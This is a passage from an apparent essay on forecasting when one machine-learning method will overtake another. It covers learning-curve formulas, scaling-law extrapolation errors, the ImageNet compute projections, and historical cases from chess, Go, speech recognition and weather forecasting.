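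error on new cases = a + b/n^α

error on the training examples = a − b/n^α

Suppose test error is a + b/n^α and training error is a − b/n^α, where n is the number of training examples and a is the floor. Their sum is 2a, which gives the floor. Their difference is 2b/n^α, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Measuring both errors therefore helps to distinguish a floor from a shallow slope, which is difficult with one curve. This fails for a network large enough to fit its training examples perfectly, because its training error is zero at every sample size.

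Cortes and colleagues used results from three smaller training sets to predict that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one when both were trained on all 60,000 digits. The result of the full training agreed well with the prediction. But it was already obvious at 12,000 examples that the new network would make fewer errors, so they were predicting the size of its lead, not a crossing. They also used a sketch of three classifiers to warn that the best one at 10,000 examples could be the wrong choice for a database of more than 15,000.

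A longer extrapolation depends more on the choice of formula, and Viering and Loog describe studies with conflicting results about which is best. A power law with a floor performed best in a study of decision trees and logistic regression on larger datasets, and in another covering 30 machine translation settings. But in a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best on 64 and a power law on only 13. That study scored the formulas only on the points used to fit them, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation.

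*LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 formulas on the first version of the learning-curve database, along with a baseline that assumes a method's error will stay at its last measured value. Four-parameter formulas generally did best at predicting the error at the largest sample size. The baseline still came third overall. It beat every formula when the fits used 80% of the data, because many curves are nearly flat by then.

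Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, measured such errors for neural networks. They fitted six formulas to training runs that used less compute, then predicted the results of the 10% of runs that used the most. Chinchilla, the standard formula for language models, adds a power law in model size, a power law in data and a floor. Its typical error was about 2–10% on five published collections of language-model results. It was roughly 17–39% on four of Bryant and Liu's own experiments, in which networks trained repeatedly on limited data, partly because the formula does not distinguish repeated examples from fresh ones.

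When two curves meet at a shallow angle, a small mistake in estimating either one can move the crossing a long way. In the opening example, misjudging one method's error by 2% changes the compute at which the curves cross by a factor of about 1.5, and misjudging it by 10% changes it by a factor of nearly 7.

Bryant and Liu proposed a formula that covers repeated data:

loss = E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

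E is the floor and L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. N is the number of parameters, T the number of examples seen, counting repeats, and D the number of distinct examples. The three terms of h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. This formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on larger compute budgets or datasets.

One of the formulas it beat was a *broken power law*, a curve whose slope changes at fitted breakpoints. Those breakpoints can only capture bends within the measured range. Bryant and Liu also stress that any fit applies to one family of designs, one source of data and one training recipe. Researchers changed all three over the decades of a typical historical takeover.

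Two recent tests on larger runs had different results. In one, Chen and colleagues tested their finding that growing a transformer during training steepens its curve. They trained one such model with eight times the largest compute budget in their fit, and the curve predicted its loss closely, overestimating it by 0.03. They did not train a standard transformer at that size, so their estimate that it would need 1.8 times the compute still relies on extrapolation. They project a ratio of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, about 8,000 times the compute of their largest run.

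In the other test, Subramanian and colleagues' weather network performed worse than its fitted curve predicted, probably because it was trained repeatedly on the same few decades of records, whereas Chen and colleagues had plenty of fresh text. A forecaster therefore has to check that the data will grow along with the compute. In the opening example, the curve has to hold over a millionfold increase in compute.

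### Predicting which of two methods will win

A forecast of a crossing has to get the order of two curves right, and good predictions of each curve don't guarantee this. *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) used the first version of the learning-curve database to compare how well fitted curves and the last-value baseline predict which of two methods will be more accurate at sizes up to 4,096 examples. The baseline always predicts that the current leader will stay ahead, so it can never predict a crossing.

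The baseline beat the fitted curves in about three-quarters of cases when the target was 4,096 examples. Fitted curves were better on average at predicting a method's exact accuracy, but not at picking the best method. Yan and colleagues also note that formulas often fail to beat the last observed value when choosing a method.

The baseline won even though crossings were fairly common. It can be wrong only when the two methods later swap places, and it picked the wrong method more than 30% of the time when given only the smallest samples. Fitted curves can beat it only if they predict more real crossings than false ones.

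Kielhöfer also tested a prediction technique that finds the four other datasets on which the same two methods had the most similar early results, then averages the later results on those datasets. With small samples, its predictions were wrong about 5–10 percentage points less often than those of the alternatives. It did best when the largest sample measured was less than about a fifth or a tenth of the target size.

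Sutton similarly expects future contests to go the way earlier ones did. But he picked contests that general methods had already won, whereas nobody chose the database's 248 datasets for their outcomes.

Koehn and Knowles's translation scores allow a small test of the recipe on a real takeover. The test assumes that each system keeps gaining BLEU points at its own constant rate per doubling of the text. A forecaster using only the scores at 0.4 and 1.5 million words would have predicted that the neural system would overtake the plain phrase-based one at about 7 million words. Using the scores at 1.5 and 6 million words instead would have given about 27 million. The actual crossing came at about 15 million.

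Those forecasts are off by a factor of about two, which is respectable, but the second started only 1.3 doublings before the crossing. Sennrich and Zhang then moved the crossing by more than thirtyfold on a different collection of text just by retuning the network, a shift that a forecaster would have missed even with perfect knowledge of the untuned curves.

### The ImageNet projections

Thompson and colleagues give the clearest warning about long extrapolations in the 2020 version of their survey, where they calculated how much compute deep learning would need to reach various error targets. They used two formulas that fitted past results about equally well. In one, compute grows as a power of performance, measured as 1/error. In the other, compute grows exponentially with performance, so each equal increase in 1/error multiplies compute by the same factor.

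The table gives the compute in gigaflops (billions of operations). The last column converts the increase into years at tenfold growth.

| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target | Power law | Exponential | Years, by each formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | 10^19 | 10^27 | 5 or 13 |
| Question answering | 4.6% | 2% | 10^15 | 10^23 | 2 or 10 |
| Object detection | 46.7% | 30% | 10^23 | 10^29 | 9 or 14 |
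| English–French translation | 54.4% | 30% | 10^23 | 10^30 | 11 or 18 |

For a 5% error on ImageNet, the two formulas give compute projections that differ by a factor of 100 million. Counting from 2020, tenfold annual growth in compute would reach the target in 2025 or 2033, while doubling every two years would reach it in about 2053 or 2106. For a 1% error, the projections are 10^28 and 10^120 gigaflops, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of formula.

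Thompson and colleagues used these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and argued that progress would otherwise stall. They did not expect anyone to reach the targets by spending that much, as even the cheaper ImageNet projection came to about $100 billion.

As of the paper's 2022 revision, the best real system's ImageNet error was still above 8.8%. This helps little in choosing between the formulas, because their projections differ only about twentyfold at an error of 9%, and some of the improvement since 2020 could have come from better methods, which neither formula separates from compute.

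### Forecasts of when machines would match people

The best-known forecasts in this history predict when machines would catch up with people. They need only one curve, because human performance stays roughly fixed.

The Deep Blue team assumed in its planning that each tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points, so the thousandfold speed-up over Belle that Hsu had hoped to try would add about 600. This implied a target speed, and the date depended on how soon the team could build the chips. Hippke's later tests of hand-built programs suggest that the 200-point figure was reasonable. But the 1997 victory over Kasparov doesn't show that the planned speed would have been enough by itself, because the team had also improved the evaluation function.

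In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. It took about twenty, but the winning program used learning, unlike the hand-built Go programs of 1997. Hut's estimate might have been right for hand-built programs, but nobody kept developing them long enough to find out.

Speech recognition researchers had a similar debate about data. Moore (2003), in *A comparison of the data requirements of automatic speech recognition systems*, compared how much data recognisers and human listeners need. He wrote that systems trained on large collections of speech readily outperformed those that relied more on phonetic or linguistic knowledge. Extra data almost always reduced errors, he wrote, but recognisers were still well short of human listeners. Researchers at the time wanted to move from 50 hours of training speech to 500 or even 5,000,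 though some doubted that more data alone would ever bring the systems of the day close to human performance.

More than twenty years later, AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reported that one system had outperformed English listeners. It had trained on more than 500 years of nonstop speech, or about 4.4 million hours, nearly 900 times the 5,000 hours that had once seemed ambitious. But the system was a deep network, not a hidden Markov model like those of 2003, so its result doesn't show how far the older curve would have continued. The result also applies only to English. According to AlphaGalileo, recognisers still face considerable challenges in almost all other languages.

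Weather forecasters had more success with a simple extrapolation, that forecasts gain one day of lead time per decade. This described physics models well for a long time, but it did not predict that a learned model would gain a day on hurricane tracks in a single step.

### Forecasts that one method would pass another

Forecasting a crossover requires a compute-performance curve for each method, and dated forecasts are hard to find. Sutton made a forecast about language models, and Thompson's group expects a return to expert knowledge, but neither specifies a year or an amount of compute.

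Researchers who use successive halving routinely predict winners, but on a small scale. They can check such a prediction within days by training on the rest of the data, whereas a forecast of a historical takeover may take decades to check.

Predicting the date of a crossover also requires results for both methods at several known levels of compute, and such records are rare. Even in weather forecasting, where physics models have a long record, learned models had a shared benchmark for only three years before GraphCast. Anyone predicting the crossover would have had very few points to fit the learned curve.
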